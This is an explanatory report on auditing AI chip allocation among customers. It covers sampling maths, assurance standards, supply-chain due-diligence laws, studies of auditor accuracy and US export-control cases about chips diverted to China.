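The designer may have thousands of shipping records, so the auditor checks a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, a record picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* records are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a chance *c* of finding at least one false record, so the chance of missing them all must be no more than 1 − *c*. Solving for *n* gives:

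*n* = ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

If 1% of records are false, an auditor needs to check 299 (*n* = 298.07, rounded up) for a 95% chance of finding a false one. For a 90% chance, which nuclear inspectors commonly use as their "high" level, 230 would be enough.

The formula leaves out the length of the list, which makes little difference if the list is long. For shorter lists, the IAEA uses *n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), where *N* is the number of records, *D* is the number of false ones and *β* is the accepted chance of missing them all. The table uses this version, with *β* at 5%.

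| Records on the list | False records | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 259 |
| 200 | 2 | 156 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9,500 |

Cedar should worry about the last row. If the designer mistreats only one customer and falsifies one record to hide it, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including that record. An auditor investigating a complaint should therefore pull the complainant's records first and sample everyone else's. It also makes sense to check all of the largest shipments, since one record may cover 100 chips and another 100,000.

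One assumption behind the calculation is that the auditor picks the records at random from a complete list. A sample can't include an order that the designer left off the list, so the auditor should also collect purchase orders from customers and look for them in the designer's system.

The other assumption is that the auditor recognises a false record on seeing it. If the auditor spots only half of the false records in the sample, the sample has to grow from 299 to 598. If a manager has signed a false report on Cedar's building that looks just like a true one, the auditor could read every record in the company and still miss it unless someone compares the report with the building.

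### What the auditor can sign

The designer and its customers have to agree on how much confidence they want to pay for. The main international standard, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), applies to claims outside ordinary financial accounts, so it would cover a statement about chip allocation. IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements* (2013) lists statements about internal controls and sustainability reports as examples of such claims.

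For limited assurance, the auditor might question the sales staff, compare shipments with production and follow up on anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also count stock, write to customers and test a proper sample. Neither level has a fixed percentage, so the 95% in the sampling formula is the auditor's choice. Both levels depend on the auditor being independent of the supplier, even though the supplier usually pays for the audit.

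Even reasonable assurance covers only material errors, those big enough to affect the decisions of people relying on the report, so an audit could miss errors that matter to Cedar. For a designer that ships 5 million accelerators a year, investors might not care about an error of 1%, but that is 50,000 chips, or five times Cedar's order. A clean opinion on the designer's total would give Cedar almost no assurance, so it needs an opinion on its own deliveries.

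Cedar could also ask for agreed-upon procedures, in which the parties agree on a list of checks and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. The accountant might report that, of 299 shipping records compared with customers' receipts, 297 matched and two had receipts dated July. This is usually cheaper, and it suits a customer that knows exactly what it wants checked. But the accountant has no duty to look further, so side agreements would go unchecked if Cedar forgot to ask about them.

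Quantity claims are well suited to reasonable assurance. The auditor can confirm Alder's deliveries in confidence and tell Cedar only whether the designer's statement was right. The work is harder when the chips pass through a server maker that won't show the auditor its records, but a contract could solve this by requiring access.

### Recomputing the queue

Suppliers have a commercial reason to prove that they follow their own rules. Fortune pointed out in 2024 that Huang needs customers to trust that Nvidia isn't playing favourites, since customers who doubt it may order more than they need or turn to AMD.

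The auditor can check a claim that the designer followed an allocation rule by applying the rule to the orders and comparing the result with the deliveries. Suppose the designer had 18,000 accelerators to ship in June and three customers waiting, with a company called Birch first in line.

| | Birch | Cedar | Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | December | January | March |
| Accelerators ordered | 8,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
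| Share under the queue if every site is ready | 8,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Share if Cedar's site can take only 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Delivered | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Whether the deliveries followed the rule depends on a single entry in the designer's files: the number of accelerators Cedar's building could take in June. If it could take only 2,000, the deliveries match the rule exactly. If it could take all 10,000, the designer broke its rule and gave Alder 8,000 chips that should have gone to Cedar.

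The auditor can test that entry against outside evidence. In 2024, CoreWeave had about 1.5 kilowatts of power capacity per GPU. At that rate, 2,000 accelerators need 3 megawatts and 10,000 need 15 megawatts. A letter from the electricity company would show which of these power capacities Cedar had.

The date of the entry matters too. If an engineer inspected Cedar's building in May and wrote down 3 megawatts, the recomputation is a real test, because the designer didn't yet know which answer it would need. If a manager filled in the form in July, after Cedar complained, the designer could have chosen a figure to fit the deliveries.

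The auditor also needs a record of the allocation rule from before the decision. A designer that can choose its rule afterwards can try a queue, proportional shares or past purchases until one matches the deliveries. To avoid this suspicion, the designer could give the auditor a dated copy of the rule and the site assessments before each quarter starts, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them. Without such records, an auditor can confirm only that some rule would have produced these deliveries, which is true of nearly any set of deliveries.

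Even with perfect records, an auditor would find it difficult to recompute allocations from Nvidia's rule as Huang described it to Patel. Huang said that if a customer's data centre or certain components for it aren't ready, "we might decide to serve another customer first". Because he said "might", Nvidia could comply with the rule by either passing Cedar over or sending it the full 10,000. An auditor could check only whether the rule allowed the deliveries.

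A stricter version would state how much power counts as ready, who decides, and whether a passed-over customer gets its old place back. The last point matters a lot to Cedar, which shouldn't have to wait until December if it goes straight to the front of the queue when its building gets power in July.

### June without Alder's order

To settle a displacement claim, the auditor has to work out how many accelerators the designer would have had if Alder had never ordered. Recomputing the allocation from the actual orders and supply can't establish this, and no record of it can exist because it didn't happen.

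If Cedar's site was ready and Cedar was next in line after Birch, the answer depends on how much of the 18,000 existed only because of Alder.

| Supply added because of Alder | June supply without Alder | Cedar's share without Alder | Cedar's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 5,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | None |

In all three cases the designer shipped 8,000 accelerators to Birch, 2,000 to Cedar and 8,000 to Alder, so the shipping records are identical. Yet Cedar lost most of its order to Alder in the first case and nothing in the third. If Cedar's site really could take only 2,000, it lost nothing in any of the three cases.

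The auditor can use production times to rule out some cases. Wafers take months to manufacture, and about ten more weeks pass between a finished wafer and a sale, so Alder's order in March came too late to add wafers for June. At most, the order prompted the designer to find extra memory or a spare packaging slot for wafers it already had. The auditor should therefore be sceptical if the designer says it increased supply to fill Alder's order.

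But the designer has a reasonable answer. Huang told Patel that Nvidia works with customers on forecasts long before they order, because chips and data centres take a long time to build. If Alder had forecast its needs a year earlier, the designer might have reserved wafers because of that forecast. So the auditor has to decide whether "without Alder" means removing only the March order or the forecast as well. Cedar's loss is large in the first case but may be zero in the second.

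The designer's supply plans from just before and just after Alder's forecast would show how many wafers and memory stacks the designer added, and whether it had planned to send any of the earlier supply to Cedar. But the plans would cover only what the designer meant to buy, so an auditor couldn't tell from them whether TSMC and the memory makers had more to sell.

An auditor could still usefully check the arithmetic and state the assumptions. For example, the auditor could report that "if memory supply had stayed as the designer planned it on 1 February, Cedar would have received between 2,000 and 5,000 accelerators." Other people can examine and dispute that claim, whereas a flat assurance that Alder's order displaced nobody would hide the assumptions it depends on.

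### Two delays with the same paperwork

Cedar may suspect that it is waiting for chips because it also buys from AMD. Two designers could each owe Cedar 8,000 accelerators in June and deliver them in December. The first delays because Cedar's building has no power. Managers at the second delay the order to punish Cedar for buying from AMD, but the building has no power in this case either, so they record that as the reason. Both designers have the same order, the same accurate site report and the same shipping record, so an auditor who relies on those records has to reach the same conclusion about both and will be wrong about one.

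This argument is valid, and checking more of the same records can't overcome it. It doesn't apply if the excuse is false, because an auditor who finds Cedar had power in June has caught the second designer in a lie. The difficult case is when the excuse is true but the designer would have overlooked it for a customer it liked.

During a real shortage, suppliers have many true excuses for how they treat customers. The Information, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Broadcom, which makes chips for networks and phones, was using the supply-chain crisis to justify its demands on customers. At the time, the US Federal Trade Commission was gathering information about whether Broadcom had forced customers into exclusive deals.

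The usual reply to the argument is that investigators of real companies have more evidence than orders and shipping records. They can also read emails, interview managers and compare how a company treats many different customers. A dispute between Broadcom and Samsung shows what investigators can establish with such evidence.

In 2020 Samsung depended on Broadcom for advanced components in its best phones. Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission imposes 19.1 billion KRW fine on Broadcom* reports that the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) found Broadcom had drawn up a strategy in December 2019 to stop Samsung from switching to competitors. Broadcom then stopped accepting Samsung's orders, demanded a long-term contract and halted all shipments. Samsung gave in and agreed to buy at least $760 million of components a year for three years, or pay the difference. It also dropped its plan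 to use a competitor's parts in the Galaxy S21.

Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Unable to Smile Even as Broadcom Faces Fine* reports that Broadcom itself compared its measures to "bomb drops" and "nuclear bombs". A company seems unlikely to use those words about a customer whose building had no power.

Both sides accepted that there had been a delay but disputed the reason. In August 2025, Broadcom's lawyer told the Seoul High Court that the company had delayed transactions only temporarily, to change the contract fairly and in Samsung's favour (Asia Business Daily, *"Unfair Transaction Delays" vs. "Favorable to Samsung"*). At the final hearing in March 2026, its lawyers argued that Samsung had broken promises to buy components and that Broadcom had never had the upper hand (Lee, 2026, *Broadcom, KFTC clash in final court hearing over $13 million fine*). The court dismissed Broadcom's case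 on 13 May 2026, though the company could still appeal to the Supreme Court (Lee, 2026, *Broadcom Loses Appeal Against FTC Fine Over Alleged Abuse of Dominant Position*).

So investigators can sometimes establish a motive well enough to convince a court. But Broadcom's motive was unusually easy to establish, because it wanted Samsung to sign a contract and had to let Samsung know what would happen if it refused. Any supplier that uses delays as a threat must make the threat clear to the customer, who can then show it to a regulator. A supplier that quietly moves a disloyal customer down the list doesn't have to tell anyone. The identical-records argument is therefore weak in cases of open coercion but much stronger in cases of silent favouritism.

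The KFTC also had legal powers and an injured customer with every reason to help, both of which a hired auditor would lack, and it still took about three years and three months to reach a decision. An auditor can read managers' emails but has no access to what they said on the phone. Interviews help if two managers contradict each other, but managers who know the audit's purpose can prepare the same answer, and a simple one such as "the site wasn't ready" is easy to give consistently, especially if it is true.

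Comparing customers is more promising, because a designer can't easily hide a pattern in its own deliveries. Suppose 40 customers have unfinished buildings, and the designer still ships to 15 of the 20 that buy only from it, but to just 5 of the 20 that also buy from AMD. If buying from AMD made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the exclusive customers would happen by chance about once in 500 times, so the auditor would have good grounds to ask for an explanation.

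Loyal customers might get their chips sooner for an innocent reason. They may have ordered earlier, or their buildings may be closer to completion, so the auditor would have to compare customers who are alike in those respects. Few such customers may be left to compare. Suppose three loyal buyers all get their chips and three AMD buyers all wait. If chips went to three of the six at random, that exact split would still occur one time in 20. The market for AI accelerators has only a few very large buyers, so this limit will often apply to the cases that matter most.

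Even the pattern among 40 customers doesn't establish whether the designer punished Cedar. The designer delayed a quarter of its loyal customers and three quarters of those who bought from AMD. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and loyalty never caused a delay, about two thirds of the delayed AMD buyers would have got their chips on time had they been loyal. Cedar could be in the remaining third, who would have been delayed anyway. A two-thirds probability might be enough for a court that decides on the balance of probabilities, but an auditor couldn't give reasonable assurance that the designer had punished Cedar, or that it hadn't.

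A designer that wanted to clear its name could instead promise that its engineers will judge every site by written criteria, without being told who else the customer buys from, and that its sales managers can't overrule them. An auditor could check whether the designer kept that promise without having to determine anyone's motives. The arrangement would be imperfect, since an engineer who visits Cedar's building will probably see the AMD racks and learn that Cedar also buys from AMD.

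## Responsible-sourcing laws and what their audits have shown

For more than a decade, electronics companies have had to check where their materials come from and how their suppliers treat workers. Cedar can't use these checks to find out why its chips are late, but they have produced thousands of filings and audits, and researchers have tested how reliable those are.

| Law or programme | Who reports, and on what | Who checks | What the public sees |
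|---|---|---|---|
| US conflict-minerals rule | Companies that file with the SEC, on tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold in their products | The SEC and, rarely, an outside auditor | An annual filing |
| EU conflict-minerals regulation | Importers of the same minerals and metals | Outside auditors and national authorities | A yearly report on the importer's checks |
| US ban on forced-labour goods from Xinjiang | Importers whose shipments customs officers stop | US Customs and Border Protection | Totals by industry and country |
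| EU due diligence directive, from July 2029 | The largest companies, on harm to people and the environment | National authorities | An annual statement |
| Responsible Business Alliance audits | Factories, on labour, safety, environment and ethics | Outside audit firms | Mostly totals and certificates |

None of these laws requires a company to report how it divides its output among customers. If Nvidia sent all its June chips to Alder and none to Cedar, its conflict-minerals filing would be the same as if it had split them evenly, because the tantalum would have come from the same smelters. Export rules do require companies to check who the buyer is, but not whether other buyers had to wait.

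### Tracing minerals

Congress passed section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to cut off money to armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what companies must do. A company whose products need any of the four minerals covered by the law must ask its suppliers where they came from. If it has reason to believe that they came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, it must investigate their source and chain of custody and file a longer report. A company that finds it has paid for a militia's minerals only has to report it. The law sets no penalty for the purchase, according to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*.

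The rule also provides for a narrow independent audit. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company designed its checks to fit a recognised framework, usually the OECD's, and whether it carried out the checks it describes. The auditor doesn't have to find out whether the minerals financed armed groups.

Hardly any company gets even this audit. In 2014 a US appeals court ruled that the government couldn't force companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", because this violated their right to free speech. SEC staff then told companies that they needed an audit only if they chose to call their products conflict free. In 2023, seven of the 1,017 companies that filed submitted an audit, and none of the 100 filings that GAO sampled at random called products conflict free. In 2017 the staff also said they wouldn't recommend action against companies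 that left due diligence out of their filings. According to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), relief from some due-diligence provisions was still in effect.

About 94% of companies in GAO's sample investigated further, but 62% of those couldn't determine whether their minerals came from the region. The figure a year earlier was 53%, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings. Both estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so companies may not have got worse at tracing. Only 15% said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not.

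Much of the difficulty arises because companies depend on questionnaires. Among companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42% had at least one supplier that didn't answer. Some suppliers list the sources for everything they make, including products the customer didn't buy.

Smelters are a better place to check because relatively few of them process the world's supply. Most companies (79%) used data from programmes that audit smelters. But smelters regard their source countries as commercially sensitive, so some programmes release one combined list of countries for all their smelters, which doesn't tell a company where its own minerals came from. At the mines, inspectors put approved minerals in tagged bags. The campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022, however, that the most widely used scheme had let minerals from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, be tagged as coming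 from approved ones.

In June, two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end the rule, or at least revise or waive it. They cited an old estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, and GAO's finding that the rule hadn't reduced violence in the DRC. GAO found that violence had spread around small gold mines, perhaps partly because gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and people in the industry told GAO that the rule had led companies to track their minerals more carefully.

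The EU's regulation, in force since January 2021, applies to companies that import the minerals and metals themselves, so a company that imports finished servers has no duties under it. Importers above certain volumes must follow the OECD's framework and have an outside audit, unless they can show that all their smelters already comply.

### Forced labour and wider due diligence

Under the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, customs officers presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by companies on a government list. To get a stopped shipment released, the importer has to show either that nothing in it came from those sources or, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it was made without forced labour. Electronics importers may therefore have to trace materials as far back as polysilicon, which is used in both solar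 panels and chips.

Factory audits are little help in Xinjiang, where several auditing firms stopped inspecting labour conditions in 2020 because workers couldn't speak freely. Still, this law gives companies a stronger reason to keep good records than the conflict-minerals rule does, since they can lose a shipment over a missing document. Customs must publish a report on any exception it grants to the presumption, but the importers' tracing documents stay private.

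The EU narrowed its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive before any company had to comply. The directive originally applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million of turnover. The amended version applies only to those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion of turnover, and drops the EU-wide rules on when victims can sue (Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I*, 2026). It also covers foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU. The duties begin on 26 July 2029, with reports from 2030 (Mondaq's *Omnibus I update*), and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover (Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I*, 2026).

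Downstream, the directive covers only businesses that distribute, transport or store products on a company's behalf. The required checks are for harm to people or the environment, so a distributor that kept Cedar waiting would not have to report the delay.

### The industry's own factory audits

The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), an industry association, runs the electronics industry's main factory inspections. Its programme completed more than 2,000 assessments in 2024, according to the *RBA 2024 Annual Report*. An initial audit covers the RBA's whole code of conduct and is valid for two years, and a later "closure" audit checks whether the factory has fixed its problems. One audit can serve all of a factory's customers.

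Outsiders mostly see audit totals. I-Connect007 reported that by the end of 2025 Foxconn had completed 85 of these audits at 65 factories and obtained 41 certificates. At least 24 of the factories therefore had no certificate, but the totals don't show what auditors found there. Cisco's *Data and Assurance* gives a 99% closure rate for its suppliers' more serious problems in fiscal 2025, excluding problems with working hours and social insurance.

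### What auditors write down

Such figures depend on what auditors choose to record. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, most often at factories making clothes, accessories, electronics or toys. They counted the violations recorded in each audit, from child labour to blocked fire exits. Because every factory was audited at least twice, they could see how the count at the same factory changed with the auditors.

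The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The table shows how that number varied, with other features of the audit held constant.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| One of the auditors has inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
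| The best-trained auditor has taken nine courses instead of two | About one more |
| The visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

Experienced teams also recorded more violations, but the benefit levelled off at roughly nine years with the company, based on the study's rounded coefficients. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

These effects are modest, but they can add up. If a factory starts paying for its own audits and gets an auditor who has been there before, the expected count falls from 6.5 to about 5.7. A customer could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the factory.

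The study's main weakness is that nobody independently measured conditions in the factories. Auditors who record more violations are probably finding more real ones, but they might just be stricter about trivial ones. Audits can also miss the worst dangers. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan whose working conditions auditors had certified a few weeks before a 2012 fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

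### An experiment with the auditor's pay

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' reports with plants' actual emissions. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. An audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports.

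Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Roughly half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

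Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also became cleaner, especially the dirtiest.

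The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the changes support one another. For instance, a plant can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose if nobody repeats the measurements.

The 80% in Gujarat and the 8% in the factory study aren't comparable. The 8% is the difference in recorded violations when only the payer changes. Plants in Gujarat could also shop around for a lenient auditor, whereas in the factory study the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay.

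### Lessons for auditing chip allocation

A chip designer that hired its own allocation auditor would repeat Gujarat's old arrangement. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor and pay it from a levy on suppliers. Picking auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms took part each year. Few accounting firms could handle a company of Nvidia's size, and some of those would already be auditing its accounts or advising its customers. With only three big HBM makers and one dominant foundry, a regulator would have few audits to judge an auditor's accuracy by.

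Repeat checks would work well for deliveries. Accelerators have serial numbers, so a second team could recount them at a sample of data centres months later. Cedar's electricity supply in June would be harder to recheck because it may have changed by the time anyone returns, so the second engineer would need to visit within days of the first.

Under the conflict-minerals rule, companies could avoid an audit by not calling their products conflict free, and nearly all avoided it this way. Similarly, if a law required audits only of suppliers that claim to run a fair queue, Nvidia could avoid one by no longer talking about its queue. Requiring audits of every supplier above a certain size would prevent this.

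The law would also have to specify what the auditor must test. An auditor working to the conflict-minerals standard could confirm that Nvidia had an allocation policy and followed the procedures it described, without checking whether Cedar got its chips when its turn came. Congress could instead follow the Xinjiang law and presume that a supplier broke its rule unless the supplier can produce dated orders and site reports. That would be harsh on honest suppliers with poor records, but it would soon lead them to keep better ones.

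In some ways chips are easier to audit than minerals. Accelerators for different customers can't be melted together as metals can, and one designer's systems contain records of most of the orders, whereas a manufacturer may have to question a thousand suppliers about its tin. Confidentiality is also less of an obstacle than with smelters, because Cedar needs only the auditor's opinion on its own place in the queue.

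A factory auditor can judge one site at a time, because a locked fire exit is a violation regardless of conditions at other factories. An auditor of chip allocation, however, has to look at every customer in the queue.

Displacement and motive claims are even less like anything in these studies. The engineers in Gujarat could catch a dishonest auditor by measuring the same chimney again, but nobody can measure what Cedar would have received without Alder's order, so there is no correct reading to use in scoring or paying the auditor.

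## Duties to know the buyer, and how checks on delivered chips have worked

While the laws on minerals and forced labour make electronics companies look at their suppliers, export controls make chip companies look at their buyers. Sellers must do "know your customer" (KYC) checks to establish who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. The US rules for AI chips are especially demanding, and two recent failures show what such checks can miss.

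A seller can't avoid these rules by not asking questions. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided learning the facts. So a seller that notices something odd about an order has to resolve it before shipping.

### Who designed the chip

A foundry may never see the products that its chips end up in. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this problem in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry due-diligence rule. It applies to outside packaging and testing firms and to "front-end fabricators", which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* defines as companies that create the circuits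 on a wafer. These companies must presume that any processor made on a 16- or 14-nanometre line, or a more advanced one, is a restricted data-centre accelerator, so it needs a licence wherever such accelerators do.

A foundry can overcome the presumption by showing that the US government trusts the designer. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent. The rule also created an interim "authorised" status for designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries friendly to the US. The foundry had to collect know-your-customer (KYC) information on these designers and report it to BIS.

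If the designer has neither status, the foundry can still avoid the presumption if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry or a BIS-approved packaging firm must certify the count. The limit lets phone chips through but stops large AI chips. Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has 19 billion transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the presumption in November 2026 but narrowed this route for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

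A transistor count is good evidence because a laboratory can open the package and check it, but a chip designer's account of its own customers is much harder to test.

The rule has little effect on competition for TSMC's capacity. A start-up must do more paperwork than Nvidia before TSMC can ship its chips, which gives established companies a small advantage. But Nvidia and AMD both have approved status, so the rule gives TSMC no reason to prioritize one over the other.

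### Warning signs and site visits

BIS also publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", that should make a seller ask more questions. Some apply to any export, such as a buyer that won't say how it plans to use a product. In May 2025 BIS added guidance for AI chips, including a warning about data centres that can't show they have enough power, cooling and space for the chips on order. A red flag doesn't automatically rule out a sale, but a seller that ignores one will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know of a problem.

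At least one published red flag is no longer useful. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, added a red flag about renting out computing power to train certain AI models for foreign companies. That red flag relied on a new export classification for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. BIS had already said it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the classification and most of the rule.

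In an end-use check, an officer visits the buyer either before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the company is real and suitable, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Chip and server makers do similar audits. These visits provide better evidence than a form the buyer fills in, but they only establish what is true on the day of the visit, and the chips could be moved the next day.

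### Who owns the buyer, and who rents the chips

A seller also has to find out who owns its customer, because the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, needs the same licence as its parent. This requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). "D:5" is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

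Chinese developers could still rent accelerators in data centres that other people owned. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

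A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At CoreWeave's 2024 ratio of power to GPUs, these would need about 1.1 megawatts, which is very little for a modern data centre.

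Morrison Foerster point out that a company can't stay below the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several sites that work as one, because the rule adds linked data centres together. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers later, even if its owner had no part in the original export. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

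The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with a US parent can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter has to report those sales.

| Duty | Status in early December 2026 | What the seller has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry presumption | In force since January 2025, with fewer ways round it since November 2026 | Who designed the chip, and how many transistors it has |
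| Licence for companies with Chinese owners, wherever they are | In force, confirmed in May 2026 | Who the buyer's ultimate parent is |
| Licence for five more countries | In force since 19 November 2026 | Where the chips are going, and whether the buyer has a US parent |
| Licence for data centres with large Chinese customers | In force since 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing services | Who will use the chips remotely |
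| AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly rescinded | |

BIS issued the November measures as an interim final rule, so they took effect at once but could change after public comments close on 19 January 2027. Licences to sell the H200 to China have their own customer checks.

The remote-access duty is the hardest of these to audit. An inspector could find every GPU in a Malaysian data centre switched on and in the right rack, and still not know who was using them from Shanghai. The evidence of who uses them is in the cloud company's contracts, payment records and logs, which the chipmaker doesn't hold. The tenants can also change long after the chipmaker has made its checks.

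### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

The foundry rule followed a failure of earlier controls. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei without a licence. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a processor made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. The processor matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government.

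Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and had given TSMC a report to prove it. BIS put Sophgo on its list of restricted companies in January 2025, the same week it issued the foundry rule.

TSMC knew its customer was Sophgo, which it could lawfully supply at the time, but its checks did not identify who would end up with the chips. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and quoted an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the design.

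The 2025 rule would have made the order much harder to place. TSMC would have had to presume the chip was a restricted accelerator, and Sophgo, as a Chinese company, couldn't have used the interim status for Taiwanese and allied designers. TSMC would then have needed a licence or a certified transistor count.

TechInsights caught the problem by examining the physical product, which works only if someone can get hold of it. Huawei sells accelerators, so a laboratory can get one, but it can't take apart a GPU running in a private Chinese data centre.

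### Fake servers in a warehouse

In the Supermicro case, people inspected the goods, but prosecutors say the goods they saw were fakes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations against an outside broker and two insiders at an American server maker. The department doesn't name the company, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) links all three to Supermicro.

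Prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants sent huge numbers of them on to China without a licence, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. If an eight-GPU server costs $400,000, $510 million buys about 10,000 GPUs, as many as Cedar ordered.

The first check required Supermicro's staff to approve the allocation of servers to this customer. According to the indictment, they relied on false documents that named the customer as the final user. Two of the accused held senior jobs at Supermicro, so people with an interest in the sale allegedly helped produce the evidence for approving it.

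Supermicro audited the customer's storage site in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and the auditors saw non-working replicas. In December, a Commerce Department officer inspected servers that the customer was supposedly storing. According to the indictment, the conspirators used replicas again and the broker lied to the officer. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether it fooled the officer. The charges followed about three months later, so investigators may already have been suspicious at the time of the inspection.

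If every machine in the warehouse was fake, testing one properly would have been enough to show it, while a bigger sample wouldn't have helped an auditor who couldn't tell a replica from a server. An auditor could have switched a server on and run a program, or asked why a customer was keeping such valuable machines in storage during a shortage. The question about storage also matters for allocation, because Nvidia says that customers without a working data centre may have to wait, yet this customer, which had a rented warehouse, got billions of dollars' worth of servers.

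The evidence the Justice Department has described came from security camera footage of the preparations for the inspection and from encrypted messages between the conspirators. A know-your-customer file would not normally include either.

The same month, prosecutors charged three people in a second case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that from about May 2023 they conspired to buy servers from a California company in the names of Thai businesses and send them to China. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matched the model number on a purchase order to a Supermicro server. Neither case includes charges against Supermicro.

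| Defendant | Role | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
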